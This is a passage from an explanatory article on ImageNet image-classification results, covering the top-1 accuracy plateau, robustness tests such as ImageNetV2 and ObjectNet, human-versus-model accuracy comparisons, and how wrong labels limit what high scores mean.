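The 91.1% result came from training with Lion, a rule for adjusting a network's weights that Chen and colleagues found through an automated search over small programs. Lion uses recent steps to set only the direction of each adjustment and moves every weight by the same amount, while most such rules change some weights more than others. With Lion, the fine-tuned BASIC-L reached 91.1%, compared with 90.9% under the older rule and 91.0% for CoCa. The margin over CoCa is about 50 images, too few to show that BASIC-L is the better classifier. Lion improved BASIC-L's zero-shot accuracy more, from 85.7% to 88.3%.

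### The plateau

The record rose by 2.6 points between the Noisy Student and CoCa papers, and by 0.1 points after that. Two papers report scores above that record. *OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2024) reports 92.4% after fine-tuning a single network trained on images, video, audio, text, depth maps and 3D scans. Its follow-up, *OmniVec2*, reports 93.6%.

There are several reasons to doubt these two figures. Both networks used only ImageNet-1k for the image part of their pretraining, in which a network learns to fill in hidden patches. A similar method from 2021, the masked autoencoder, reached 87.8% with ImageNet-1k images alone. OmniVec later trained on two more collections of labelled photographs, but these are tiny compared with the billions of images used to train BASIC-L. Video, sound and text would have to account for most of a 4.6-point gain, on a test where other teams were improving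 by tenths of a point. The OmniVec paper also contradicts itself on Places-365, a scene-recognition test, giving the network's accuracy as 63.5% in a table and 61.6% in the text. For OmniVec2, OpenCodePapers links to no code and lists only 89.3%, the score before fine-tuning. The best-supported record is therefore still 91.1%.

Other recent results are lower, but most come from different tests. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 89.3% for a Meta model with 2 billion weights, trained on billions of Facebook and Instagram posts. They froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on its output. This shows how useful the model's features are without further adjustment, which matters to a company that wants one model for many tasks. Freezing also lowers the score. ViT-G/14 reached 90.45% after fine-tuning but only 89.0% when frozen. If fine-tuning helped Xray-Visual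 as much, it would score close to 91%.

Mishra and colleagues call 89.3% a new best for frozen models. Their comparison also lists the same score for PEcore, another Meta model, and 89.5% for Google's ViT-22B, though the latter was obtained with a slightly different procedure.

In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained an updated vision transformer with about 305 million weights from scratch on ImageNet-1k, using no outside images. It reached 86.0%, compared with 85.4% and 85.5% for the best earlier networks in their comparison. The original 2020 design scored 84.85% under the same training, so five years of refinements added just over one point. ViT-L/16, a model of the same size with the older design, gained more than that from JFT's 300 million images.

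Top-1 accuracy has plateaued partly because few teams now fine-tune their largest models just to gain a tenth of a point on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues say they were not trying to maximise their ImageNet score, and Mishra and colleagues were building a model for search and recommendations. Wrong labels also limit how much a higher score would mean.

### A second test set

Years of reusing the same validation images could have produced models overfitted to them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this by building a new test set, ImageNetV2, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, again using Flickr photographs and Mechanical Turk workers. The new set has 10 images per category, or 10,000 in all.

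Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. Each point gained on the old images went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones, so the newest models lost slightly less than the older ones. They should have lost the most if researchers had been tuning their models to the validation set, because they came after the most tuning. The progress was therefore real, and the drop needs another explanation.

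Recht and colleagues suspected that their new images were slightly harder than the originals. They had recorded what share of workers agreed that each image showed its category, and had tried to match these shares to those of the original images. When they kept only images with very high agreement, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching was flawed because only a few workers judged each image, which made the measured agreement partly luck. If 7 of 10 workers accept a photograph, it may be one that 70% of all workers would accept, or a worse one that happened to get generous judges. Flickr searches return many poor matches, so the selected images include more overrated photographs than underrated ones and are harder than they appear. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an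 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from how the new images were chosen, and is weak evidence of how models cope with ordinary new photographs.

### Unfamiliar views and broader training

ObjectNet, which was designed to be difficult, produced a much larger drop. Photographs on the web tend to show objects from typical angles in typical places, such as a chair standing upright in a room. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that varied the background, the object's rotation and the camera angle. The set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On those 113, leading models' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points. The models had evidently learned from ImageNet to rely on typical views.

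A better model usually does better on every test set, so a higher score on new images doesn't by itself show that a model copes better with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

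Here acc<sub>old</sub> and acc<sub>new</sub> are the accuracy of model f on the original and the new images. The function β gives the accuracy on new images expected from a model's original accuracy, based on ordinary models trained on ImageNet. A positive ρ means that the model does better on the new images than expected.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models. Most had almost no effective robustness on natural photographs, including many that resisted artificial distortions such as blur. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped in several cases, but most of the accuracy gap remained.

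CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, narrowed the gap much further. It learned from 400 million captioned images and scored 76.2% on ImageNet zero-shot, the same as ResNet-101, which was trained on ImageNet in the usual way. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 64.3%. On ObjectNet, the scores were 72.3% and 32.6%. These differences, 5.8 and 39.7 points, are CLIP's effective robustness with ResNet-101 as the baseline.

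Part of this advantage came from not training on ImageNet. Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted test sets. The classifier had apparently learned patterns that hold in ImageNet but not elsewhere.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The scores below, collected by Mishra and colleagues, are for frozen models with a linear classifier, except those for ViT-G/14 and ViT-22B, which come from a different procedure.

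| Model | ImageNet validation | ImageNetV2 | Gap in points | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G/14 | 89.0% | 81.3% | 7.7 | 69.6% |
| ViT-22B | 89.5% | 83.2% | 6.3 | 74.3% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 7.8 | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 7.5 | 78.6% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 7.7 | 80.2% |
| Xray-Visual | 89.3% | 81.4% | 7.9 | 83.8% |

A model with a higher validation score can also lose more accuracy on new images. Xray-Visual scores 0.9 points higher than DINOv3 on the validation set, but both score 81.4% on ImageNetV2, so Xray-Visual drops by 7.9 points and DINOv3 by 7.0. Based on the relationship Recht and colleagues found between the two scores, Xray-Visual should lead by about 1 point on ImageNetV2. The tie could be due to chance, since a score on 10,000 images typically varies by about 0.4 points. Xray-Visual leads by 4.8 points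 on ObjectNet, so neither model is more robust on every kind of new image.

The gap between accuracy on the validation set and on ImageNetV2 is now 6 to 8 points, down from 11 to 14 in 2019, but the narrowing may only reflect higher accuracy overall. The gap has not narrowed when measured as a ratio of errors. ResNet-101 made 1.5 times as many mistakes on ImageNetV2 as on the validation set, and Xray-Visual makes 1.7 times as many.

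The improvement is clearer on ObjectNet. ResNet-101 misclassified 67.4% of ObjectNet images, and Xray-Visual misclassifies 16.2%, about a quarter as many. Over the same period, error on the validation set fell by only a little more than half. Much of the improvement on ObjectNet had come by 2023, when BASIC-L with Lion had a zero-shot error of 17.1%.

Among the best models, ImageNet accuracy is now a poor predictor of performance on unusual photographs. ViT-G/14 and PEcore differ by 0.3 points on the validation set but by 10.6 points on ObjectNet. When Mishra and colleagues used a language model in place of the part of their model that processes captions, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.1%, while the score for matching Instagram videos to related advertisements rose from 62.4 to 67.0.

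## Human error, wrong labels and the highest meaningful score

The 5.1% error rate often quoted as human performance on ImageNet is one person's score on 1,500 images. Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford lab that organised the contest, set it in 2014 as a comparison for GoogLeNet's result. Later tests with more people and fairer scoring showed that trained people can do better than the programs that first beat this figure. Relabelling projects have found that roughly 6% to 16% of the official labels are wrong, which makes the highest scores hard to interpret.

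### Karpathy's test

People make mistakes on ImageNet even though people checked its labels, because checking a label is easier than choosing one. A Mechanical Turk worker only had to say whether a photograph showed a Border terrier, whereas someone taking the test has to pick "Border terrier" from 1,000 categories.

Karpathy built a web page that showed a test image beside the full list of categories, with similar categories next to each other and 13 example photographs for each. The user could search the list and picked five categories per image. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014) describes how Karpathy first tried the page on colleagues, some of whom had worked on the contest for a while. Even after Karpathy used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, they kept overlooking some, and their error rates reached 13% to 15%.

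Karpathy then practised on 500 validation images and labelled 1,500 test images, at about one a minute. Some dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes each. His error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. Russakovsky and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.022 that chance alone would give a person such a lead. Their calculation treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different images. An image-by-image comparison is more sensitive. GoogLeNet alone missed 72 images and Karpathy alone missed 46, and a gap this large would have a probability of about 0.008 if the two were equally accurate. Karpathy's lead in 2014 was therefore probably real.

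A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on those images. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, counting an image as correct if either of them got it right gives an error of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. This scoring is generous to the annotators because it gives them up to ten guesses between them. The 2.4% also rests on just five missed images, and the organisers thought two of those had wrong labels.

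Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. The table gives the organisers' approximate counts for the main causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Karpathy (76 mistakes) | GoogLeNet (102 mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar species or breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Not realising that the category exists | 18 | not applicable |
| Several objects in the image | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example photographs | 4 | not applicable |
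| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Colour or contrast filter on the photograph | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy or other abstract depiction | 0 | 6 |

Karpathy made 46 of his 76 mistakes by confusing similar species or forgetting categories. Both are gaps in knowledge that more practice should reduce. GoogLeNet had learned the dog breeds but missed things any person would see, such as sunglasses on someone's face.

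In a February 2015 update, Karpathy wrote that human accuracy has no single value because it depends on how much effort and expertise people bring. He guessed that a group of dedicated experts might reach 3% error, with about 2% as an optimistic limit.

### The claims of 2015

That same month Microsoft announced that its researchers in Beijing had reached an error of 4.94%, which they described as the first result "to surpass human-level performance" on the ImageNet task. They had averaged six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation set.

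The lead over Karpathy was 0.16 percentage points, equivalent to two or three images in a sample of 1,500. The uncertainty in Karpathy's own score is much larger. Its 95% interval is

$$5.1\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{1500}} \approx 5.1\% \pm 1.1\%$$

or about 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's 4.94% lies well inside this range, so the result was a tie with one trained person. ResNet's 3.57%, later in 2015, lies below the range and did beat Karpathy. The winning error fell below Karpathy's 3% guess for a group of experts only in 2016, by a hundredth of a point, and more clearly in 2017.

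The Microsoft researchers warned that their result did not prove that computers are generally better than people at recognising objects. Most people can see at once that a picture shows a bird or a flower but can't name the species, as ImageNet requires. The researchers also noted that their system still failed on images that are easy for people, especially those that require understanding the scene. For example, it missed 38% of the test images labelled "spotlight".

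### Five people and a fairer test

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, replaced top-5 scoring with multi-label evaluation, which accepts any class present in the image but allows only one guess. Three of them spent three months judging 182,597 predictions by 72 models on about 40,000 images. Half the images came from the validation set and half from ImageNetV2, the newer test set. They found more than one correct class in 18.2% of the validation images. Typically, top-1 accuracy was 8.9 points lower than multi-label accuracy, and top-5 accuracy was 7.4 points higher.

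Five members of the team then trained for the task. They practised on groups of similar animals with immediate feedback, wrote a guide with entries for 431 categories, and had 100 example photographs per category to consult. Each labelled 2,000 images, half from each test set, over four weeks. The table compares their multi-label accuracy with that of ResNet-50 and FixResNeXt. FixResNeXt was the best model in the study and had also been trained on a billion Instagram images. The last two columns cover only the 590 categories of inanimate objects.

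| Participant | Validation set | ImageNetV2 | Validation set, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| FixResNeXt | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

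On the validation set, the five people scored close to the best model, FixResNeXt, with three above it and two below. Person E's lead of 1.8 points has a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence because E was the best of five. On ImageNetV2, all five people beat the model, because its accuracy fell by 5.9 points and theirs changed by less than one point. If the new photographs are slightly harder, as the work on how they were chosen suggests, the difference had little effect on trained people.

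People were better than the models at recognising objects. All five scored at least 97% on the validation images of objects, compared with 95.0% for the best model, and their lead on ImageNetV2 was 8 to 11 points. Most of their mistakes were on animals. Nine of the ten images that all five people got wrong were of dogs and the other was of a monkey, whereas 19 of the 27 images that all 72 models got wrong were of objects.

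The study's design is biased towards people because the participants also decided which answers counted as correct. After the test, they reviewed their own answers, mixed with model predictions to hide the source of each. Persons A, B and C had also seen the test images during the first round of reviewing, though not in the six months before training. D and E had not seen them and still scored higher than the best model, although D's lead on the validation set was only 0.2 points.

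Shankar and colleagues estimate that their five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015, so the first claims of superhuman accuracy were premature under this scoring. By 2022 the best models had passed 97% on the validation images with multi-label scoring, about level with Person E. Vasudevan and colleagues then reviewed every remaining mistake by a few of these models. Guo notes in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) that roughly half were not mistakes, because the model had named another class that fitted the image. About 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

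### How many labels are wrong

A label error, in the strict sense, is an official label that names a class not present in the image. Estimates of how often this happens range from 0.3% to 15.7%, mainly because the people who checked the labels had different expertise and followed different rules.

The lowest estimate comes from the organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, who checked 1,500 test images by hand in 2014 and found five wrong labels. Later estimates are too much higher for chance to explain the gap, since five in 1,500 is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 0.8%. The organisers probably caught only errors that a non-specialist would notice. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), for example, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled it as a sidewinder, an American snake that looks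 nearly the same. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that when ecologists helped to check 13,450 validation images, mostly of wild animals, they found 12% of the labels wrong, and more than 90% in some categories.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, selected 5,440 validation images to check because a ResNet-50 network's predictions strongly favored another class over the official one. Five Mechanical Turk workers then said whether each image showed the official class, the predicted class, both or neither. The official label counted as an error if fewer than three of them accepted it, which was the case for 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set.

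Northcutt and colleagues call this a lower bound because nobody checked the other 44,560 images. A network that has learned a wrong label from its training data will predict the same label, so this method tends to miss the most systematic errors. However, the count includes 597 images that most workers said showed both classes. Without these, the share is 4.6%.

Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set from scratch. Their seven annotators studied related categories together, revised unclear definitions, looked up species on iNaturalist, a site with expert-checked wildlife photographs, and drew a box around every object that stood out. The resulting labels, called ReImageNet, contradict about 12% of the official ones. Under the new labels, 33.3% of images contain more than one ImageNet class and 3.8% contain none. Earlier relabellings found more than one class in only 11%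 to 22% of images. The share depends heavily on how thoroughly annotators search, and the ReImageNet annotators at first tried to label every visible object.

ReImageNet's annotators were not wildlife experts, and they saw suggestions from AI models, which may have influenced them. An official label for a tiny object in the background can count as wrong because nobody drew a box around the object. The team is still making a second pass through the images but expects only minor changes.

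Guo, a researcher at Meta, compared ReImageNet with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes proposed by models. Excluding the 2% of images about which the ReImageNet annotators were unsure, Guo counts 11.1% of the official labels as wrong under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL. The two agree on whether the official label is right for only 86% of images. These figures imply that the official label is wrong under both for roughly 6% of images and under just one for 14%. About 6% is therefore a fairly firm minimum for the share of wrong labels, close to the figure from Northcutt and colleagues, and much of the rest depends on how one separates similar classes.

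| Source of the estimate | Images examined | Wrong labels | Highest score without repeating a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues | 1,500 test images | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 flagged validation images | at least 5.8% | at most 94.2% |
| ReImageNet, as counted by Guo | All validation images except unsure ones | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| ReaL, as counted by Guo | Validation images | 15.7% | 84.3% |

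### A ceiling that models can pass

The last column assumes a program that names only classes truly present in the image. If 11.1% of the official labels are wrong, the program is marked wrong on all of those images and can score at most 88.9%. To reach 88.9%, it would also have to guess the official label correctly for another 30% of images, which have a correct label but show several classes. If it chose at random between two classes for each of these, it would score about 74%, with 58.9 points from the correctly labeled images that show a single class and 15 from the images that show several.

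The best models score 91% on the original labels. If Guo's figure of 11.1% wrong labels is right, these models must reproduce the wrong label for at least 2% of all images. They must also be good at guessing which of several objects in an image the official label refers to.

The results for EVA-02, the most accurate model Volkov and colleagues tested, give a better estimate. On the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class, its prediction matched the official label 91.33% of the time, or about 43,940 times. It predicted a class actually present in the image only 42,570 times, so at least 1,370 or so of the matches must be with wrong labels. These images have 4,150 wrong labels, so EVA-02 repeated at least about a third of them. For another third, it predicted a class that was actually present.

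Models can learn to predict wrong labels because the training and validation labels came from similar searches and similar workers. If photographs of sidewinders are often labeled "Saharan horned viper" in the training set, a network learns to use that label and is marked correct when the validation set contains the same mistake. It can also learn which object in a photograph the label usually refers to. Volkov and colleagues note that the label typically reflects the search term that found the photograph, which may not describe the most prominent object. Shankar and colleagues describe a validation image labeled "picket fence" that has a gown and a groom in the foreground. A network trained on many pictures from such searches can pick up subtle clues about the search term.

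Random errors have no pattern to learn, so the models' success at predicting wrong labels suggests that many of these errors are systematic. Northcutt and colleagues found direct evidence of this on mislabelled images, where larger networks such as NASNet matched the wrong official labels more often than the small ResNet-18 did, but matched the corrected labels less often. The effect was too small to change the ranking of models on the whole validation set, but it would have put ResNet-18 ahead of ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images had been six percentage points higher.

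Guo's data support the same conclusion. For about four-fifths of the wrongly labelled images, at least one of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels gave the official label. Some of these matches are probably chance confusions between similar classes, since only one of the 66 models has to match.

Labelling problems also account for most of the images that no model gets "right". All 66 classifiers missed the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict have a wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show several classes, and only 11% are correctly labelled and show a single class. Anyone who builds a harder benchmark from such images therefore risks collecting label errors instead of hard images.

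Label errors therefore set no strict upper limit on the score, but they make a high score harder to interpret. If ReImageNet is right about which labels are wrong, a model that scores above roughly 89% must match some of them. A gain of a few tenths of a point in that range could come from better recognition or from better imitation of the labelling process, and the score alone doesn't show which.

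### Scores on corrected labels

Scoring against ReImageNet raises a model's accuracy by counting any class present in the image as correct, but lowers it by no longer giving credit for matching a wrong official label. The table shows the net effect on the 48,114 images with at least one valid class. The last column covers images that show a single class and have a wrong official label.

| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet | ReImageNet, mislabelled images |
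|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% |
| SigLIP2-g | Image and caption | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |

Supervised models, which learned the categories from ImageNet's labels, gain at most 1.2 points. For EVA-02, the two effects almost cancel out. Multimodal language models, general chatbots that accept images, gain 5 to 6 points. They are much less accurate overall, but they name the right class more often when the official label is wrong, probably because they depend less on ImageNet's labelling patterns.

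Correcting the labels can reverse a close ranking. SigLIP2-g was 0.3 points behind EffNetV2 on the original labels and is 0.8 points ahead on the new ones. EVA-02 stays in first place, but its lead over SigLIP2-g shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.4. Some of this shift could come from the relabelling method, because the annotators saw suggestions from a captioned-image model and, in the second pass, from multimodal language models. If those suggestions swayed them in doubtful cases, the new labels favour models of the same kinds.

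EVA-02 is right on about 97% of the images whose official label ReImageNet confirms, but on only about a third of the mislabelled ones. Part of that gap comes from labelling habits the model has learned. Many of the mislabelled images also show animals that are hard to tell apart, which is often why they got the wrong label.
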